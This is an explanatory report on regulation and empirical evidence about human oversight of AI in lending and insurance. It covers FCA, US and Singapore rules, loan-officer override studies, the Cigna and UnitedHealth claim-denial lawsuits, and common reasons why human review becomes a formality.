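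Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that they failed to take steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken. Most other staff, including reviewers, come under simpler conduct rules, one of which is to act with due skill, care and diligence. A handler who never opened any documents could in principle breach that rule. If her target left her no time to open them, she would have a good defence, though the manager who set the target might not have one.

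Managers have complained that they don't know what "reasonable" means for AI. In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee therefore called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid liability. In March the FCA agreed to share examples of good and poor practice. It published them on 19 October, with 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

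The FCA met the deadline, and several of its examples concern oversight:

- Senior managers need not become technical specialists, but they must understand the risks well enough to oversee them, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains.
- Good practice includes training the people who oversee AI. The FCA found firms that had introduced AI before setting up its governance and tried to add this later, which left gaps in accountability, National Law Review reports.
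- Firms should be able to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

In a later statement on AI agents, the FCA said that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible even if an outside supplier built the system. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and what controls it needs.

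The FCA may not have given the Treasury Committee what it wanted. The examples create no new requirements, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that they are illustrative. They should help a manager to recognise bad practice, but copying a good example would not prove that she had taken reasonable steps. She would still have to decide, for instance, how many files a handler can properly review in a day.

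### Effective challenge in banking

Banking supervisors have long worried about people trusting models too much. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main US bank regulators, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance mentioned pay and company culture as ways to strengthen the incentives, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason not to find fault with it.

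The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several related documents, including advice from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, which now calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. It mentions incentives only briefly, as a possible conflict of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them.

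The new guidance is narrower than the old one. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes fixed rule systems with no statistical theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which banks have least experience of checking, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should work out suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. The OCC planned to ask for views on how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

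The UK's counterpart is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but it does not cover insurers. These banks must make a senior manager responsible for model risk and have people independent of the developers validate the models. Under SS1/23, they should also consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions, which the American guidance does not cover.

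The duty of effective challenge concerns models, so it supports the validator more than the lending officer. A validator with enough standing could have a faulty model withdrawn, which would protect thousands of applicants. But she would not know about the husband whose severance payment did not fit the form. The Federal Reserve encourages banks to seek feedback from the people who use a model, and through that feedback a lending officer could report such a case to the validator.

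### American insurers and Singapore

In the US, the states regulate insurance, so there is no single national rule. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings the state regulators together, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half of the states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, and that regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for managing their use of it. The programme should cover who is responsible for what, and how the insurer trains and supervises its staff. Insurers can match their controls to the risk, and may consider factors such as how far people are involved in the final decision.

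Some states go further on health insurance. In California, a law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting an AI tool refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision, considering the patient's medical history. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director has had to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. These laws are unusually precise about the reviewer's profession and what the reviewer must consider, but they do not cover home insurance claims, such as one for a leaking pipe.

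The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Firms would list their AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would apply controls that match the rating, including human oversight. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for the whole process. Firms would have 12 months to adjust after the final version came out.

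### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be able to depart from a recommendation, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". He objects that experiments give little reason to think people can do what these policies expect, because people often follow bad recommendations and often make the result worse when they override an algorithm.

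If that is right, a requirement for human oversight may be worse than having none. An agency can justify buying a faulty system by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes, then blame that official for missing one. Green calls this a false sense of security and thinks it legitimises systems that nobody should use.

He was writing about government, but the risk exists in insurance too. Under the American model bulletin, an insurer can cite human involvement as a reason for lighter controls elsewhere. If its handlers accept almost every recommendation because they have no time to do otherwise, the insurer has relaxed its other controls for a check that barely works. The FCA similarly found that firms can rely too heavily on manual review, which gives them false comfort while problems with the model go unsolved, Lewis Silkin reports.

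One reply is that newer laws require more than a person's presence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the overseer to have competence, training and authority, and the ICO would not count a reviewer who merely passes recommendations along as meaningful human involvement. These duties would rule out some of the worst arrangements, such as giving a reviewer a "pay instead" button when a team leader routinely reverses the payments. The Act also sets requirements for data quality and the accuracy of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot lawfully leave every problem to the overseer.

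This answers only part of Green's objection. A firm can hire capable people, train them and give them authority, and they may still miss most of the system's errors. None of these rules clearly requires the firm to check whether they do. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and would give the public a say in whether to approve it. A bank or insurer could meet the first requirement without any change in the law. Before relying on its reviewers to make the system safe, it could slip files with known mistakes into their normal work and count how many they catch.

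## Do lending staff catch the AI's mistakes?

Lending staff catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. In several studies people improved on the system's decisions overall, but in one very large experiment software working alone did better than people working alone. How well staff do depends largely on whether they have information about the borrower that the system lacks, and on what their employer rewards.

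Most of the researchers below varied how much say people had over real loans, or found lenders that had done so, and looked at what happened. None of them planted files with known mistakes in a bank's ordinary work.

### People against software at a car lender

A bank that asks people to check software should know how well people decide without it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports an unusually large test. One of the ten biggest car lenders in the US introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, with an equal chance of each, so that neither got the easier applicants. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

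The software's loans were more profitable for the lender, at 2.7 percentage points above the underwriters' 26.4%. The software's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, even though they paid about 0.44 points more in interest. Borrowers would probably not see the higher rate as an improvement. Most research on lending staff measures the lender's results, but Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ask whether a savings bank's customers gain from having a person involved in investment advice.

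The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate from them. Lenders also bid against each other for each dealership's loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win a bid could take a risky borrower just below the 125% line and offer a low rate. In the data, the underwriters' borrowers just below the line were riskier and had lower rates. After three years, the default rate on the software's loans in that range was 8 percentage points (38%) lower than on the underwriters' loans.

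The software's advantage was also larger for loans whose outcome was hard to predict, such as those to people with low credit scores and heavy debts. This raises doubts about the German banks' practice of sending yellow-light applications to a risk analyst, because a person may be no better than the software at judging uncertain cases. Sending them to an analyst makes sense if she can find out more, for example by asking for invoices, but not if she only looks at the same figures again.

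Jansen and colleagues compared underwriters with software that replaced them, but did not test whether the underwriters could have improved the software's decisions by reviewing them, as human oversight requires.

### Letting lenders adjust a score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing oversight. They studied trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay for goods after delivery. The 428 suppliers in the experiment all used Credit2B, a service whose neural network estimated whether a customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. Many suppliers had internal controls that made it hard for staff to depart from the recommendation.

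At the end of November 2018, the researchers added a slider to the screens of about half the suppliers, chosen at random. It started at the recommended limit, and staff could move it up or down to reflect their own expertise and private information. The suppliers did not know they were in an experiment. Those with the slider began to depart 18% further from the recommendations, relative to the others. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more overall.

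Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Almost all the improvement came from privately owned customers that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For customers listed on a stock exchange, and for private ones with a social media account, the suppliers without the slider did just as well. The likely reason is that the model already had plenty of information about these businesses, so staff had little to add. Staff could add more about the obscure customers. For example, one supplier's notes recorded that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start, a detail that a credit score is unlikely to include.

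Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. This may not have been a mistake, because suppliers with the slider also received many more orders, and a sales-minded supplier might accept some late payers in exchange. But the order data covered each supplier as a whole, so Costello and colleagues could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers given more credit.

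The experiment has other weaknesses. It lasted two months, which is a short time to judge credit decisions. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Even before the experiment, lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Finally, the lenders were suppliers, and a supplier who talks to a customer every week knows far more about them than a bank officer who meets an applicant once.

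### When does an override help?

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to improve on a good model. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 loan applications right, and wrongly approving a loan does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. Now suppose three officers review its recommendations.

| Officer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
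| Overrides selectively | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Overrides often | 30 | 8 | 22 | 24 |

The officer who often overrides the model catches the most mistakes but has by far the worst results. Overriding a correct recommendation adds a mistake, so overrides reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than half of them are correct. Ten of the 100 recommendations are bad, so an officer who picked cases at random would be correct one time in ten. To do better, she needs some sign that distinguishes the bad recommendations from the good ones.

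Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. There were four conditions: evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone, though the size of the gain varied between conditions.

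Lu describes how this happened in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about the research. The algorithm was very accurate, so it usually made sense to accept its recommendation. In a few cases, though, its reasons seemed to contradict each other or did not fit the application. As an invented example, a model might recommend refusing the decorator but list her years of punctual repayments as a main reason. Wang and colleagues call this "self-contradiction".

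A contradiction made the evaluator more likely to disagree with the model, and made the disagreement more likely to be right. Suppose that contradictions turn up in six of the model's ten mistakes and in three of its 90 correct recommendations. An officer who overrides the model in exactly those nine cases would correct six mistakes and add three, leaving seven instead of ten. She can do this without being a better judge of credit than the model, because she only needs to notice when its reasons are contradictory.

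Evaluators who saw the reasons were better at choosing when to override the algorithm, though they did not disagree with it much more often than those who did not see them. Wang and colleagues also found that people and the algorithm often disagreed because they approached decisions differently, and that these differences did not improve the results. Beyond a certain point, more disagreement made the decisions worse.

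According to Lu, the main benefit was fewer wrongful rejections, with no significant rise in wrongful approvals. The evaluators corrected particular rejections rather than becoming more lenient towards everyone.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, report a related result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to reconsider cases, which made their predictions more accurate and reduced gender bias. This fits the idea of self-contradiction, since an evaluator can only tell that a reason is odd if the file contains something to compare it with. Reading a fuller file takes time, though, and a reviewer with a target of eight minutes may not have enough.

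Looking for contradictions doesn't catch every mistake. In the German case of the severance payment, the software's reason for refusal was consistent with everything on the form, so an officer who checked only whether the reasons made sense would have upheld the refusal.

### A second look at the interest rate

People can also review a price that software has already set. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied LendingClub, a large American platform on which investors funded loans to individuals. An algorithm set the interest rate, and the platform then picked some borrowers for verification, which allowed a person to review the case. It chose some of these borrowers at random. Using applications from 2007 to 2020, the researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

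Borrowers who had a human review were charged significantly higher interest rates, and those increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted. The reviewers might have spotted a risk that the algorithm missed, or the higher rate might itself have pushed people into default. Woo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016, which should have affected interest rates without changing how risky individual borrowers were. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted real risk.

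Woo and colleagues think the reviewers did this by interpreting the same information differently. That is possible, but the reviewers' advantage might instead have come from verification revealing something that the algorithm did not have. Woo and colleagues accept that some increases were probably just caution. If a reviewer expects more trouble over a borrower who defaults than over one who pays too much, she has a reason to set the rate above her own best estimate, and a careful borrower then pays extra.

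### Loan officers with the final say

At a Chinese lender to small businesses, loan officers made lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone until mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the decisions after seeing the system's recommendation. The lender brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024.

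The system uses gradient boosting and more than 20,000 pieces of data about each applicant. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes online with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

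These officers often overrode the system, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. On average, they lent about 162,000 yuan where the system would have lent 127,000, and charged 14.5% interest where it recommended 18.2%. The researchers estimated that the average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with 12,109 if the lender had followed the system. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

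Chen and colleagues then asked when officers did better or worse than the system. The table shows the difference in profit between loans with each feature and other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent. For a loan of 160,000 yuan, one point is 1,600 yuan.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
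| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are unusually long | +0.37 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for information the system had already used | −0.48 |
| Employee who prepared the application works in a remote area | −0.60 |
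| Officer was behind colleagues on number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The gains at the top come from soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The German adviser who knew about the severance payment also had soft information.

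Several of the losses come from pressure or favouritism. A large screen in the lender's meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time, and officers who were behind made worse decisions. Tiredness probably explains the results for peak hours and holidays, though the effects are small.

Chen and colleagues attribute two of the other losses to algorithm aversion. Officers did worst with borrowers who had other loans, even though the system is good at weighing up complicated debts and the officers' screens mark these borrowers. One officer told the researchers that ten years of experience gave the staff better judgement than the model. The second sign of aversion is less convincing. An officer who asks to see a business licence that the system has already processed may distrust the software without good reason, but she may also have noticed something odd and be checking the original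 document, as the claims handler should have done with the plumber's report.

In July 2024, the lender began to give equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted when judging their performance. After that, what officers learned about a family's support or a firm's prospects added more to profit, and losses linked to shared home towns and remote areas were no longer significant. But losses from algorithm aversion, tiredness and falling behind colleagues grew. Officers apparently relied more on their own judgement when they had more to lose from a bad loan, even where the system's judgement was better.

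### Loans that nobody made

The lender made each loan on the officer's terms, so Chen and colleagues could not observe the profit the system's terms would have earned and had to calculate it. They assumed, among other things, that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the loan the system recommended as on the one the officer made.

Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, finds this assumption the most troubling part of the research. Suppose the system recommends lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower repays 120,000 before defaulting. He might have repaid the smaller loan in full, but the calculation assumes he would have repaid only 60% of it, and so attributes a loss of 40,000 yuan to the system's recommendation. Officers do the most damage when they lend more than a borrower can repay, and the assumption understates that damage.

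The calculation could also overstate the value of the soft information in officers' notes if it understates the risk of lending more. An officer who learns that a borrower's son will help with repayments may lend more, and larger loans usually earn more as long as borrowers repay.

Chen and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with only the loans that were unlikely to default. This is somewhat reassuring, but the repeat analysis excludes the loans for which the objection matters most. Very few borrowers in the sample ultimately failed to repay their principal, partly because the lender pursues late payers hard and may contact their relatives. A profitable loan can therefore still make the borrower miserable.

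The data also cover only approved loans, since Chinese privacy rules prevented the lender from keeping rejected applications. If an officer refused someone whom the system would have accepted, that case is missing. The lender told the researchers that this rarely happened. Liu suggests reporting how often it did, because a share below 5% would matter little, while 20% or 30% would call for much more caution. He also proposes relying on outcomes the lender observed, such as how many days late each borrower paid. Until someone does this, the finding that officers add to profit on average is weak. The evidence that they do worse under pressure or with people from home is easier to believe, partly because it agrees with what happened at the American car lender.

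### Do reviewers remove the AI's bias?

The AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

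In February 2023, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose behaviour they could measure. Each participant did two tasks. For the lending part, they played a trust game in which each player borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300. Players could then send the lender any amount, including nothing, and sent back 108 on average. For the hiring part, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes.

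The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" one used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one left out gender and nationality. In the lending task, the generic AI was correct about 92% of the time, compared with about 85% for the fair one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers did not hold back a separate set of applicants for testing.

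The reviewers were 1,411 professionals in the two countries, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources (HR). Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had sent back in the trust game. 460 reviewers decided alone, 474 received recommendations from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. The screen showed pluses and minuses for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

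The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic AI as much as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation.

Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans, so human review did not remove the generic AI's bias.

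Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants often rejected advice that would have earned them more, partly to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians, for example, each preferred applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as without one. In their introduction, the researchers say that both tendencies matter, which seems the better description, because people who mostly ignored the generic AI still shifted towards its bias. A bank therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will protect its customers from a discriminatory system.

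The team then interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions and least happy for it to judge personal qualities. They believed they were better than the AI at weighing an individual's situation. That may be true in a bank, but in the experiment they had the same facts as the AI.

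They also said they did not find out whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In response, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Joint Research Centre, recommends giving staff data on their own performance and possible biases. The research paper adds that firms should review overrides, because an override can introduce discrimination as well as correct it.

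The experiment is a better guide to how people respond to biased advice than to how they assess a loan. Returning money in a trust game shows willingness to repay, but many real borrowers are willing to repay and can't afford to. Lenders also don't normally have to choose between two applicants, since they can approve both. The main results combine the bankers with the HR staff, so they can't show whether bankers alone would have done better.

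### Why the results differ

These studies differ most clearly in how much private information the reviewers had. Suppliers knew their customers, and the Chinese officers spent half an hour with each applicant, so both could learn things that were unavailable to the model. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no private information, so when they departed from the AI they could add only their own judgement and preferences. LendingClub's reviewers are a possible exception, if Woo and colleagues are right that they had no information beyond what the algorithm used.

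Incentives can push reviewers in either direction. An underwriter who needs to win a bid will charge too little, and one who fears blame for a default will charge too much. Both would probably attribute their pricing to experience. The Chinese lender's new bonus scheme reduced favouritism but also made officers more likely to ignore good advice, which shows how hard it is to correct these incentives.

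Whether staff catch mistakes also depends on the quality of the model. Dell'Acqua, who studied recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people may put in less effort when the AI is more accurate, as do Sterz and colleagues. Models can also get worse. Khoei, who studies American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that people adapt to a sudden change faster than an automated system, which has to wait for new data and retraining. Human review might therefore be valuable in a recession even if it adds little in a normal year.

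The information reviewers saw on the screen affected their decisions but did not always improve them. Wang and colleagues found that seeing the algorithm's reasons helped people choose which recommendations to reject. In another experiment, 150 lending professionals made more accurate decisions when they saw a simplified risk signal. The Joint Research Centre also showed its participants reasons, so those with the generic AI could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman. The researchers had warned them about discrimination but had not told them what to do about it, and their choices still shifted towards men.

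## When does human review of insurance claims become a formality?

Human review is a formality when the reviewer does not affect which claims the insurer pays. Two disputes in American health insurance are the most detailed public examples of how this might happen. In both, patients accuse an insurer of using software to refuse claims that a doctor should have judged. The insurers deny it, and no court has yet decided who is right.

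### Cigna: 300,000 refusals in about 100 hours

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. It calls the list PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on each claim with the list, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can refuse it as medically unnecessary.

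In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has not confirmed these figures. If they are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all the refusals together, and one doctor who refused 121,000 claims would have spent about 40 hours. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters they signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

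One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

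Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process to speed up payment, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually, that doctors receive no more than 50 at a time, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims.

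Both sides' numbers could be true. Even with a limit of 50 claims, a doctor could sign all 50 in ten seconds. The 300,000 refusals would be under 1% of claims if Cigna handled more than 30 million in those two months, which is possible for a company with 18 million members. A more useful figure would be the share of mismatched claims that doctors paid. If it was close to zero, their review was probably little more than a formality.

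Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let them pursue legal claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, given its own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts, but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

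By late August 2026, only two of the six plaintiffs remained. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that both sides were still collecting evidence and had not yet argued whether the case could cover other patients.

### UnitedHealth: a prediction of when patients will go home

The second dispute concerns patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth covers many of them through Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict. Based on the experience of similar patients, it estimates how long someone will stay in a nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards.

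Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to refuse necessary care and knew the model "has a 90% error rate" (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026), though no court has tested that figure.

UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training and apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to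 review whether the patient still qualifies for cover.

Using nH Predict to set review dates matters even if everything else in this account is right. UnitedHealth points out that the coordinator has the final say over the date, and a review can end in approval. But an estimate of a short stay could still lead doctors to consider ending cover sooner, even if the tool never recommends a refusal.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, to proceed. The court will therefore rule on whether people actually made those decisions, not on whether each patient deserved more care.

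In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on many subjects, including reviewers' pay and performance and the company's internal AI review board. The judge drew on a US Senate report from October 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary. Senate investigators had found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' allegation, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

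UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It does accept, for example, that it did not cover some of the care of Gene Lokken, who had broken a leg and ankle and whose estate is the first named plaintiff. The court had not certified the case as a class action at that point. The plaintiffs had until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

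The two systems work differently. PxDx is a fixed rule system with no machine learning. Cigna's claim that it is not an algorithm is hard to accept, because software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. nH Predict makes predictions from past cases, as a machine-learning model would, but UnitedHealth calls it only "data-driven" in its court filing and does not name the type of model. If the allegations against Cigna are true, an insurer can turn its doctors' review into a formality with software that only compares codes with a list.

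Neither dispute involves motor, home or life insurance, where there is much less evidence on how handlers review AI recommendations. Motor claims handlers check repair estimates rather than doctors' opinions, and the time they have may differ. The causes below probably apply to them too, but much of the evidence for those causes comes from outside insurance.

### Six reasons why review stops working

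*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), collects many examples of human review that failed. The EDPS checks how EU institutions use personal data. It does not supervise insurers, and the paper contains no legal interpretation.

Lack of time is the simplest cause, and it can be part of the business plan. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for 78 doctors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim the usual way, after a nurse and then a doctor have looked at it, can cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the new refusals would save money only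 if nobody reviewed them properly, so telling doctors to take more care would not have solved the problem.

Targets can make a hurried review worse. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them a reason not to open the files. The EDPS describes a similar problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to check the demands, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

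Some reviewers lack the authority to disagree in practice, even if their job description grants it. From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's group, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

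People read evidence differently when they have already seen the verdict. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, they became significantly less accurate, even if they were experienced. If handlers have no time to reach their own decision first, an insurer could ask them to answer one question about the evidence instead. Before seeing the recommendation on the kitchen floor claim, the handler could read the plumber's report and tick "sudden" or "gradual". If her answer contradicted the summary, she would know that something was wrong.

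Long runs of correct recommendations also make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's older experiment, recruiters with a more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applications less well than those with a less accurate one. Security staff who screen X-ray images face the same problem, since almost every bag is harmless. Some of their machines add fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately show screeners whether they caught them.

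The slowest cause is that handlers lose the ability to decide claims unaided. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people competent, yet people are still expected to step in when something unusual happens. An experienced handler who starts using AI summaries still knows what plumbers' reports look like and where the important sentence tends to be. A handler who has only read summaries may not, and the insurer won't notice until she has to work without the tool.

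### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that firms and lawmakers often make but that can be wrong. The table uses invented examples to apply them to insurance claims.

| Mistaken assumption | What could happen at an insurer |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A flood brings in claims unlike any the tool has processed |
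| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It recommends refusal with no sign that the case is unusual |
| Automation does not influence people's judgement | After reading "slow leak", the handler finds signs of one in the report |
| Nothing is automated if a person supervises | Handlers accept every refusal, so the tool decides in practice |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | A team leader reverses the payments that handlers approve |
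| People and machines work better together | A handler delays good decisions and misses bad ones |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | The "pay instead" button opens a six-page form |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat reason makes a wrong refusal more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Managers buy a weak tool because "the handlers will catch it" |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has explained when to overrule the tool |
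| Reviewers are able to do it | The handler can't concentrate after 50 similar files |
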